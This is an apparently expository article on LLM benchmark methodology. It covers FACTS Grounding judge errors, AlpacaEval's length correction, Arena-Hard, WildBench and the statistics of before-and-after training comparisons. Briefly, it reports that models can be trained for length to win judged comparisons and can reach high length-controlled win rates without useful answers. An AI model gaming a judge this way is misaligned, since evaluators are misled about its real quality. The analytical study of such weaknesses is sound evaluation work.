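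Cheng and colleagues ranked the candidate judges by macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on grounded and ungrounded answers and averages the two results. They used it because a judge that passed everything would agree with the human raters on 79% of these answers, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), while catching no ungrounded answers. That judge's macro-F1 would be about 44 out of 100, compared with just over 65 for each of the chosen judges. The new judges have a higher macro-F1 than the old ones, mainly because they catch more ungrounded answers.

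The wording of the judge's instructions strongly affects the pass rate. GPT-5 passed 88% of the 320 answers with the old instructions and 64% of the same answers with the new ones.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. On these 320 answers, the average pass rate would drop from 86% with the old judges to 70% with the new ones. The leaderboards show a similar drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 85.3% on LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, apparently from version 1, and 69.9% in Cheng and colleagues' results for version 2.

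### How much a small difference means

The judges' mistakes also blur the differences between models. If a fraction $p$ of a model's answers is grounded and both judges make mistakes at the rates above, the expected score before the eligibility check is

$$\text{score}\approx 0.78\,p+0.42\,(1-p)=0.42+0.36\,p$$

A model whose answers were all grounded would score 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score 42%, so a real 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 3.6 points.

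Running this formula backwards to recover each model's true rate gives results that make no sense. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% in December 2025, below the minimum the formula allows. GPT-4.1's score of 45.6% would mean that only a tenth of its answers were grounded. Ineligible answers could explain part of this. The judges' error rates probably also vary from model to model, for instance because a reply with five unsupported claims is easier to catch than one with a single unsupported claim.

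Error rates that differ between models are a bigger problem for close comparisons than shrinkage, because they can change the models' ranking. Suppose two models each give grounded answers 80% of the time, but GPT-5 wrongly rejects 22% of the first model's grounded answers and 32% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely. GPT-5's pass rates for the two models would then differ by 8 points. If the other judge treated both models alike, the models' average scores across the two judges would differ by 4 points, although the models are equally reliable.

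Judges may also score their own answers too highly. In version 1, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, which is why they used several judges. Version 2 uses one judge from Google and one from OpenAI, and both are also among the models being ranked. If GPT-5 scored its own answers about three points too high, its average across the two judges would rise by about one and a half points.

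The published margins of error don't cover any of this. Most are about two points either way, which is roughly what chance in the choice of 1,719 prompts would produce alone. A 30-point gap between two models is very likely real, but a gap of three or four points could come from the judges, even when it is larger than the published margin.

### Scores in December 2025 and March 2026

These are some of the version 2 scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025:

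| Model | Grounding score (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | ±3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | ±3.0 |

The second, third and fourth models are too close to rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is larger, but differences in the judges' error rates could still produce it.

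Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues don't explain either drop. Longer answers could be one cause, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

The two lowest scores in the table belong to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, but it scored 33 points higher than o3. These models differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether correctness rewards cause factual errors.

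By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 ranked first on grounding with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. That is two points above December's top score, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too small a difference to count as clear progress.

### The four-part FACTS suite

Version 2 of FACTS Grounding is one of four benchmarks in the *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. Kaggle holds the private prompts and runs the tests.

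| Benchmark | What the model receives | Public and private prompts | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A document and a request | 860 + 859 | The document supports every claim, and the answer addresses the request |
| Parametric | A short factual question, with no tools | 1,052 + 1,052 | The answer matches the reference answer |
| Search | A harder question and a web search tool | 890 + 994 | The answer matches the reference answer |
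| Multimodal | An image and a question about it | 711 + 811 | The answer covers the essential facts and contradicts none |

Parametric tests closed-book factuality with questions such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Questions in Search usually need several steps, and every model gets the same search tool so that the test compares models rather than search engines.

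The headline FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies. Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 with

$$\frac{69.0+46.1+76.4+83.8}{4}\approx 68.8$$

In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 67.71%. That is below Gemini 3 Pro's December average, so the older model must have been removed from the list or rescored since then.

A plain average gives grounding the same weight as questions about images, whatever a particular user needs. It can also make very different models look alike. In the December results, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same FACTS Score:

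| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is by a wide margin the better choice for summarizing contracts, while o3 is the better choice for answering trivia questions without a search tool. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four scores separately.

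Cheng and colleagues deliberately made Parametric hard by keeping only questions that five open models had all failed to answer from memory, so low scores on it don't mean that models get most everyday questions wrong. The researchers also required each answer to appear in Wikipedia, so models have probably seen the answers in training.

### When a model declines to answer

On Parametric, a model can also say that it doesn't know. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for cases where it can't decide. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hedging rate is the share that it doesn't attempt. Attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions that it gets right, or

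$$\text{attempted accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{hedging rate}}$$

These measures rank o3 and GPT-5 differently:

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 |

Out of every 1,000 questions, o3 would get about 570 right, decline 19 and get up to 411 wrong. GPT-5 would get 557 right, decline 133 and get up to 310 wrong. A user who switched from o3 to GPT-5 would lose 13 correct answers and avoid about 100 incorrect ones. If declining does no harm, the switch is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does at least 13% as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true for most purposes.

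The FACTS Score uses plain accuracy, so it puts o3 ahead on this benchmark. Cheng and colleagues point out that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy, as it is under a correctness reward.

Attempted accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model could score 100% by answering only the one question it was sure of. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and answered only 16.0% correctly, close to the bottom of the 15 models. Yet its attempted accuracy of 49.6% was the seventh highest, slightly above the 48.7% of GPT-5.1, which answered 43.2% of all the questions correctly.

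Cheng and colleagues also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is low whenever either is low. GPT-5 scores 59.7 to o3's 57.6, and GPT-5 mini falls back behind both at 24.2. F1 assumes one trade-off between wrong answers and missing ones, which may not suit a doctor or a quiz player. Readers can apply their own trade-off by using the accuracy and the hedging rate together.

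## AlpacaEval: win rates and the correction for length

An answer can meet every written constraint and contain no unsupported claims, yet still be less useful than another. AlpacaEval has a judge model compare answers directly. Stanford researchers released it in 2023 as a quick test for Alpaca, their small instruction-following model, and it became a standard measure of chat quality.

### From 805 comparisons to a win rate

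AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from five older collections. Most are short and simple. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example and counts more than 20 requests for recipes. By its count, only 3% of the instructions involve mathematics and 6% involve code. As with FACTS Grounding, a model can therefore gain little by solving harder problems.

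The model answers each instruction once. The benchmark pairs each answer with a stored answer from a reference model and shows both to the judge in random order. The original version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's answers won 95.3% of these comparisons, which left little room for better models to score higher. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, version 2.0 replaced both the reference and the judge with GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024.

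Version 2.0 also replaced the judge's verdict with a probability. The judge outputs a single token that names the better answer, and the benchmark records how much probability the judge gave to each choice. If $p_i$ is the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to instruction $i$, then

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805}p_i$$

If the probabilities that the judge prefers the model's answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is their average, 60%. Counting each probability above 0.5 as a full win would give 67%. A win rate of 50% means that the judge favors neither the model nor the reference model on average. The win rate doesn't measure how many answers are good, so a model that scores 30% may have answered every request acceptably.

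### Why longer answers won

When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the original GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one 68% of the time, and human raters preferred it 64% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters on 62.2% of comparisons, close to the 65.7% for a single human rater.

Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information. In one example from the documentation, a judge compared two answers about how US states got their names. Its explanation described the losing answer as accurate but less comprehensive, and listed the winner's wider range of examples and bold headings as strengths. A user who wanted a short explanation might have preferred the losing answer.

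AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people seemed to share the judge's preference for longer answers. They later came to doubt their human data, since the paid raters tended to favour long answers and lists over factual accuracy. The leaderboard also gave model developers a reason to train for length, because they could gain many points from even a mild preference in the judge.

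### The regression behind the corrected score

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's preferences. Let $d$ be the number of characters by which model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$ exceeds the answer of the reference model $b$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $d$. The predicted probability that $m$ wins is

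$$q=\mathrm{logistic}\big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/\sigma)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logistic}(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns any number into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50%.

The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the model's general advantage over the reference, whatever the instruction or length.

The length term, $\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/\sigma)$, expresses the length difference in standard deviations. The tanh function limits the result to between −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference when it evaluates this model's answers.

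In the final term, the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the reference model. When $\gamma_x$ is high, other models tend to beat the reference on that instruction. The factor $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how closely the evaluated model follows that pattern.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged. They also put a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ to make the correction harder to exploit.

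To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the length term disappears, and the score is the average of what remains:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the fit gives $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$, $\phi_{m,b}=0.8$ and $\psi_m-\psi_b=0.5$, and the standard deviation of the length differences is 600 characters. Three of the instructions look like this:

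| Instruction | $\gamma_x$ | Extra characters | Length term | Predicted win | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week of meals | 1 | 600 | 0.61 | 67% | 52% |
| Explain inflation | 0 | 1,200 | 0.77 | 59% | 40% |
| Name a good first telescope | −1 | 300 | 0.37 | 37% | 29% |
| Average | | | | 54% | 41% |

For the question about inflation, the full sum is $-0.4+0.77+0=0.37$, which gives 59%, while the sum without the length term is $-0.4$, which gives 40%. The model appears to beat the reference on these three instructions, but the regression attributes its lead to length.

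Like a raw win rate, the corrected score gives the reference model exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 41% into 59%. Dividing the win rate by answer length would be simpler but would lose these properties.

The correction works only if answer lengths vary enough. If every answer is far longer than the reference's, the tanh is close to 1 for every instruction, and the length term is nearly constant. The regression then can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem and notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it.

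In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), preference training raised the average length of a small Mistral model's answers from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5% raw and 18.4% length-controlled. The extra length may not have helped it win, or there may have been too few short answers for the regression to detect length's effect. Tsai and colleagues did not validate the correction for answers this long.

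### Evidence for the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the length correction makes the scores agree better with human opinion. They compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the length-controlled one. There was little room for improvement, and the p-value for the difference was 0.07, so chance could still explain the increase.

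Those 38 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes it easier for rankings to agree. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.92 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena for 20 top models in April 2024. The Kendall correlation was 0.78, which implies that the two rankings disagreed on about 21 of the 190 possible pairs of models. Lin and colleagues used a different correlation measure on top-ranking models and found that the length correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.87 to 0.89. Both groups were introducing rival benchmarks, but their results fit the usual pattern that models of similar strength are hard to rank.

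Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues point out that its voters may also reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

They also tested how easily a change in prompting could move the scores. They asked each model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and separately to answer in as much detail as possible. These are some of the results, which date from 2024:

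| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
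| GPT-3.5 Turbo | corrected | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrank from 41 points to 10. It did much less for Claude 2.1, whose range fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report the spread relative to each model's average score, which fell from 25% to 10% overall. This relative spread fell partly because the correction raised the weaker models' averages.

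Some of the remaining change in win rate may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. The correction is meant to remove only the judge's preference for longer answers, but no one knows how large a gap would remain with a fair judge.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. Answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the reference. The correction raised GPT-4's score from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

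### What the correction leaves in

Features of style other than length can also influence the judge. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the original judge preferred that answer 69% of the time, compared with 61% for human raters. AlpacaEval's developers also found that judges gave style more weight than content, including factual accuracy. The judge has no document or answer key, so a well-organised answer with a wrong date can beat a plain one with the right date. The regression could include a term for lists or any other measurable feature, but the standard version corrects only for length.

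The choice of judge also affects the scores. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with three different judges. All three ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. But the scores varied widely. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The five models were fairly different, so the stable order is weak evidence that judges would agree about close competitors, or about a model trained on text that one of them wrote. Tsai and colleagues cite later work in which judges favoured models trained on the judge's own text.

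Another problem is that GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers date from 2023 and are now weak compared with those of leading models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 reference models on Arena-Hard v2.0, a similar benchmark with 750 prompts. Rankings of the other models were least accurate with the strongest and weakest references. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not be used to tell the others apart. A weak reference causes the same problem by losing to every other model on many prompts. They report similar results on AlpacaEval's instructions.

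Even with a well-chosen reference, 805 instructions may be too few to compare models that perform similarly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, reliably detecting that small advantage takes 617 such prompts. On Arena-Hard, only about 54% of prompts separated a typical pair of models, so the benchmark would need about 1,140 prompts in total.

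The published standard errors can understate this uncertainty. For a raw win rate near 50%, the standard error when each comparison counts as a whole win or loss is $100\sqrt{0.25/805}\approx1.8$ points, and Tsai and colleagues report values up to 1.9. AlpacaEval's standard error for their length-controlled scores was at most 0.26, but that figure measures the error of the regression fit and leaves out the variation due to which instructions are in the test. A reader who took it for an ordinary standard error would treat a one-point gain as well established.

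Researchers have shown that a model can get a very high length-controlled win rate without giving useful answers, so a high score is evidence of quality only if someone has also read the answers and found them useful.

### WildBench and Arena-Hard

Lin and colleagues designed WildBench around harder and more realistic requests. Its 1,024 tasks come from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied IFBench's prompts. Some tasks include several earlier turns. In one, a user asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, full of data and references to ancient India.

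Each task comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which two language models drafted and people reviewed. For the essay, the judge has to consider whether it is long enough, contains the data and is clearly structured. The checklist makes the verdict easier to inspect.

WildBench has two scores. WB-Score grades a single answer from 1 to 10, and the benchmark then rescales the grade. WB-Reward compares the answer with those of three reference models of different strengths. It gives 1 point for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slightly worse one, and -1 for a much worse one.

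WB-Reward handles length with a simple rule instead of a regression. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a chosen number of characters. With a threshold of 500, a slightly better answer with 600 extra characters would earn nothing, while a much better one would keep its full point. Anyone can check how the rule affected a particular comparison, but the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule doesn't correct for length when the judge rates the longer answer much better.

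Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 user questions on Chatbot Arena. They had a language model score the questions for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then sampled 500 from the highest-scoring topics. The judge model writes its own answer, then compares the two candidate answers on a five-step scale, once in each order. Lin and colleagues report that more than 57% of the 500 questions concern coding and debugging.

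Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists o3-mini as the reference for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones. The official scoring corrects for length and also for markdown formatting, an element of style that AlpacaEval does not correct for. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that the official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

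Arena-Hard is less suitable than AlpacaEval for isolating the side effects of training on mathematics. Its hard prompts include math questions and logic puzzles, so a model could score higher because it solves these better, even if the letters and explanations it writes got worse. Scoring the creative prompts separately avoids most of this problem.

AlpacaEval's agreement with human voters has also weakened on newer models. In 2024, Li and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with Chatbot Arena. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, using version 2.0, newer models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, found an average of 0.48, so about a quarter of model pairs were ranked in the opposite order. Comparing every model with every other, instead of with a fixed reference, raised the average only to 0.495. The choice of reference is therefore not the main cause, and the judge's preferences probably differ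 from the voters'.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still report AlpacaEval results in 2026, mainly in papers on preference training for small open models. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports it along with two uncorrected versions. The official leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu.

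The standard judge is also no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses. The benchmark stores the reference answers, so they are still available, but new evaluations need a different judge.

Many papers had already changed the judge, the reference or both. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as judge. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) goes back to text-davinci-003 as the reference. Tsai and colleagues use GPT-4o as judge and test each model against two references. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7% against GPT-4o and 49.6% against an older GPT-4, with the same answers and the same judge. Two papers reporting "AlpacaEval 2.0" can differ by about 18 points because of the reference alone.

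*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but uses each model's own untuned version as the reference, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. The untuned version is a better reference than GPT-4 Turbo for a study of training, because a 50% win rate means the judge saw no overall change. But the paper reports only raw win rates. It tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, which may not remove the preference.

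No single benchmark has replaced AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard v2.0 is the closest successor for comparing newer models, and Chatbot Arena is still the usual source of human votes.

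## Combining benchmarks and comparing a model before and after training

Studies of RL on mathematics usually test a model on several benchmarks before and after training, then summarise the changes in one or two numbers. The summary can give one benchmark far more weight than the rest. The scores also depend on which prompts are in the test and how the researchers ran it.

### Three summaries of the same scores

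A plain average, such as the FACTS Score, treats every percentage point alike, whichever benchmark it comes from.

An average relative gain divides each benchmark's change in score by its score before training, then averages the results. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 14%. This gives credit for progress on hard tests, but it makes benchmarks with very low starting scores dominate the average.

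The Transferability Index, which Huan and colleagues introduced, compares two average relative gains. Suppose a group contains $k$ benchmarks, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the scores on benchmark $i$ before and after training. The average relative gain for the group is

$$G_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{v_i}{u_i}-1\right)$$

and the index for that group is

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}}=100\cdot\frac{G_{\text{group}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

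An index of +30 means that the average relative gain on the untrained tasks was 30% of the gain in mathematics. If the model improved in mathematics, a negative index means an average loss on the untrained tasks. Dividing by the gain in mathematics is meant to make lightly and heavily trained models comparable.

### Recomputing the index

Huan and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. They call four of the benchmarks they did not train on "non-reasoning": IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting made-up content).

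| Benchmark | Before | After RL | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | +18.2 | +182.0% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | +5.0 | +14.0% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | +6.3 | +9.3% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +0.8 | +1.2% |
| Average | 45.7 | 53.2 | +7.6 | +51.6% |

The relative gains in mathematics were 328.5% on AIME 2024, 308.6% on AIME 2025, 45.4% on MATH500 and 21.1% on OlympiadBench, for an average of 175.9%. The index is therefore

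$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}}=\frac{51.6}{175.9}\times100\approx+29.3$$

which matches the published value. About 88% of the non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, and under 1% comes from IFEval. Without CoQA, the index would be +4.6.

A score can also gain several times its starting value but lose at most 100% of it. If the RL model had failed every constraint in IFEval, its index would still have been about +15.

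The denominator has a similar weakness. The two AIME tests, with only 30 problems each, supply 91% of the average gain in mathematics.

Very low starting scores can make the index almost meaningless. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has an index of +104.5 on the same four tasks, although its IFEval score fell from 30.7 to 28.9. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3, and that one-point increase accounts for 80% of the net gain. The base model scored zero on both AIME tests, so including them would have required dividing by zero. Leaving them out reproduces the published index.

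### How the index can reverse an ordering

Huan and colleagues also trained two SFT models from the same base. One imitated a stronger model's answers with the chain of thought included, and the other imitated answers written without one.

| Training | Untrained tasks, change in plain average | Untrained tasks, average relative gain | Mathematics, average relative gain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
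| RL | +7.6 points | +51.6% | +175.9% | +29.3 |
| SFT with chain of thought | −24.5 points | −64.8% | +157.0% | −41.2 |
| SFT without chain of thought | −16.6 points | −45.1% | +18.0% | −250.2 |

The SFT model with the chain of thought lost more on the untrained tasks by both direct measures, but its index is much milder because it gained nearly nine times as much in mathematics.

For losses, the index measures how much a model loses per unit of mathematical improvement. This is useful to a developer who wants better mathematics and will accept some losses elsewhere. For someone who wants a model for letters and summaries, the size of the losses is more useful, and the model with an index of −250 has smaller losses.

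A small gain in mathematics can inflate a positive index in the same way. On a second group of benchmarks, covering science, code, planning and medicine, the SFT model without a chain of thought has an index of +741.5, while the RL model has a published index of +79.6 despite a higher average score.

Two of the published indices for this second group don't follow from the published scores. Recomputing them gives +83.9 instead of +79.6 for the RL model, and +85.7 instead of +68.6 for the SFT model with a chain of thought, which puts the SFT model slightly ahead. We can check this only because Huan and colleagues published every benchmark score.

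### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts its makers could have written. For scores that are either pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the score and $n$ is the number of prompts. For a prompt-level score of 70% on IFEval's 541 prompts, this is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/541}$, or about 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends about 3.9 points either way.

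Huan and colleagues report instruction-level accuracy on IFEval, which has 834 constraints according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). If the constraints were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points. But constraints in the same prompt apply to the same answer and may fail together, which could raise the standard error to a little over 2 points. The RL model's gain of 0.8 points is about seven constraints, so it is weak evidence of any change.

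If two models answered separate sets of prompts, the errors would combine to $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx2.8$ points for the difference. In a before-and-after study, both versions answer the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in choosing prompts cancels out. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that pass before training and fail afterwards, and $c$ the share that change the other way. The paired standard error is

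$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Only the prompts whose result changed contribute to $b$ and $c$.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3-14B on IFEval with its chain of thought switched on and off. This compares two modes of one model rather than two stages of training, but the arithmetic is the same. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

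| | Passes with thinking | Fails with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without thinking | 385 | 29 |
| Fails without thinking | 26 | 101 |

Thinking lowered the score by three prompts, or 0.55 points. The unpaired standard error would be 2.6 points, while the paired one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{55/541-(3/541)^2}{541}}\approx1.4\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.2 to +2.1 points. If the same share of prompts changed result, narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,900 prompts, seven times as many as IFEval has.

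Although the net change was small, 55 results changed, and not all of those changes were random. Senthil Kumar found that, across the Qwen3 models, thinking tended to make it easier to meet constraints on counting and overall structure but harder to meet constraints that require an exact form.

Two versions of one model tend to agree more often than unrelated models do. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, for typical pairs of models, the paired error of a difference is about as large as one model's own error, which would be about 2 points here.

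Some of this error comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces that part. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and 2 to 4 points paired with averaging. Miller advises against switching to greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, just to reduce noise. The switch can change the expected score and make the results depend more on which questions are in the test.

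The formulas above can still understate the uncertainty, because CoQA asks several questions about each passage and those questions are not independent. On DROP, another reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Benchmarks graded by a judge model add another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the applications it studied, because they ignored variation from choices such as the judge and the wording of its instructions. Using the same judge before and after training removes some of this variation, but if training has changed the model's style, the judge's bias towards a particular style can still distort the comparison.

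None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training. A second run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and testing one model on more prompts can't measure that difference.

### The same model with different scores

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on nearly the same mathematics problems. Some of their scores for Qwen3-14B-Base, before any training, are very different from those of Huan and colleagues:

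| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 54.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 66.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 35.8 |

The two groups' base-model scores on ACPBench, a test of planning, differ by 44 points, which sampling error can't plausibly explain. After RL on mathematics, their models scored almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1. The base model could probably already do much of the planning, but Huan and colleagues' procedure didn't detect it. With the other group's base score of 54.3 as the starting point, the relative gain of Huan and colleagues' RL model on ACPBench would fall from 511% to 20%, and its recomputed index for that group of tasks from +84 to +14.

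The non-reasoning index is about +125 for the results of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, with one of the four mathematics tests replaced by another. Yet their model lost more than six points on both IFEval and HaluEval. Its CoQA score rose from 11.8 to 53.6, and this gain again outweighs all the other changes.

Neither paper explains the gap in base scores, but several differences in procedure could produce one.

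A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. A base model may respond quite differently to the same question with and without these markers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used each model's own template. Huan and colleagues ran ACPBench and MC-TACO in lm-evaluation-harness, where the template is optional, and they don't mention one in describing their evaluation settings. Turning the template on also changes the spacing before the answer, according to the software's *Chat Templates* page.

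Scores also depend on how the software extracts answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Co-rewarding* that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. After RL with an answer key, it scored 87.3% on GSM8K. The model could probably already solve many of these problems before RL but didn't give its answers in a form the software could read. Learning to do so is useful, but the threefold rise in score would then overstate the improvement in mathematical ability.

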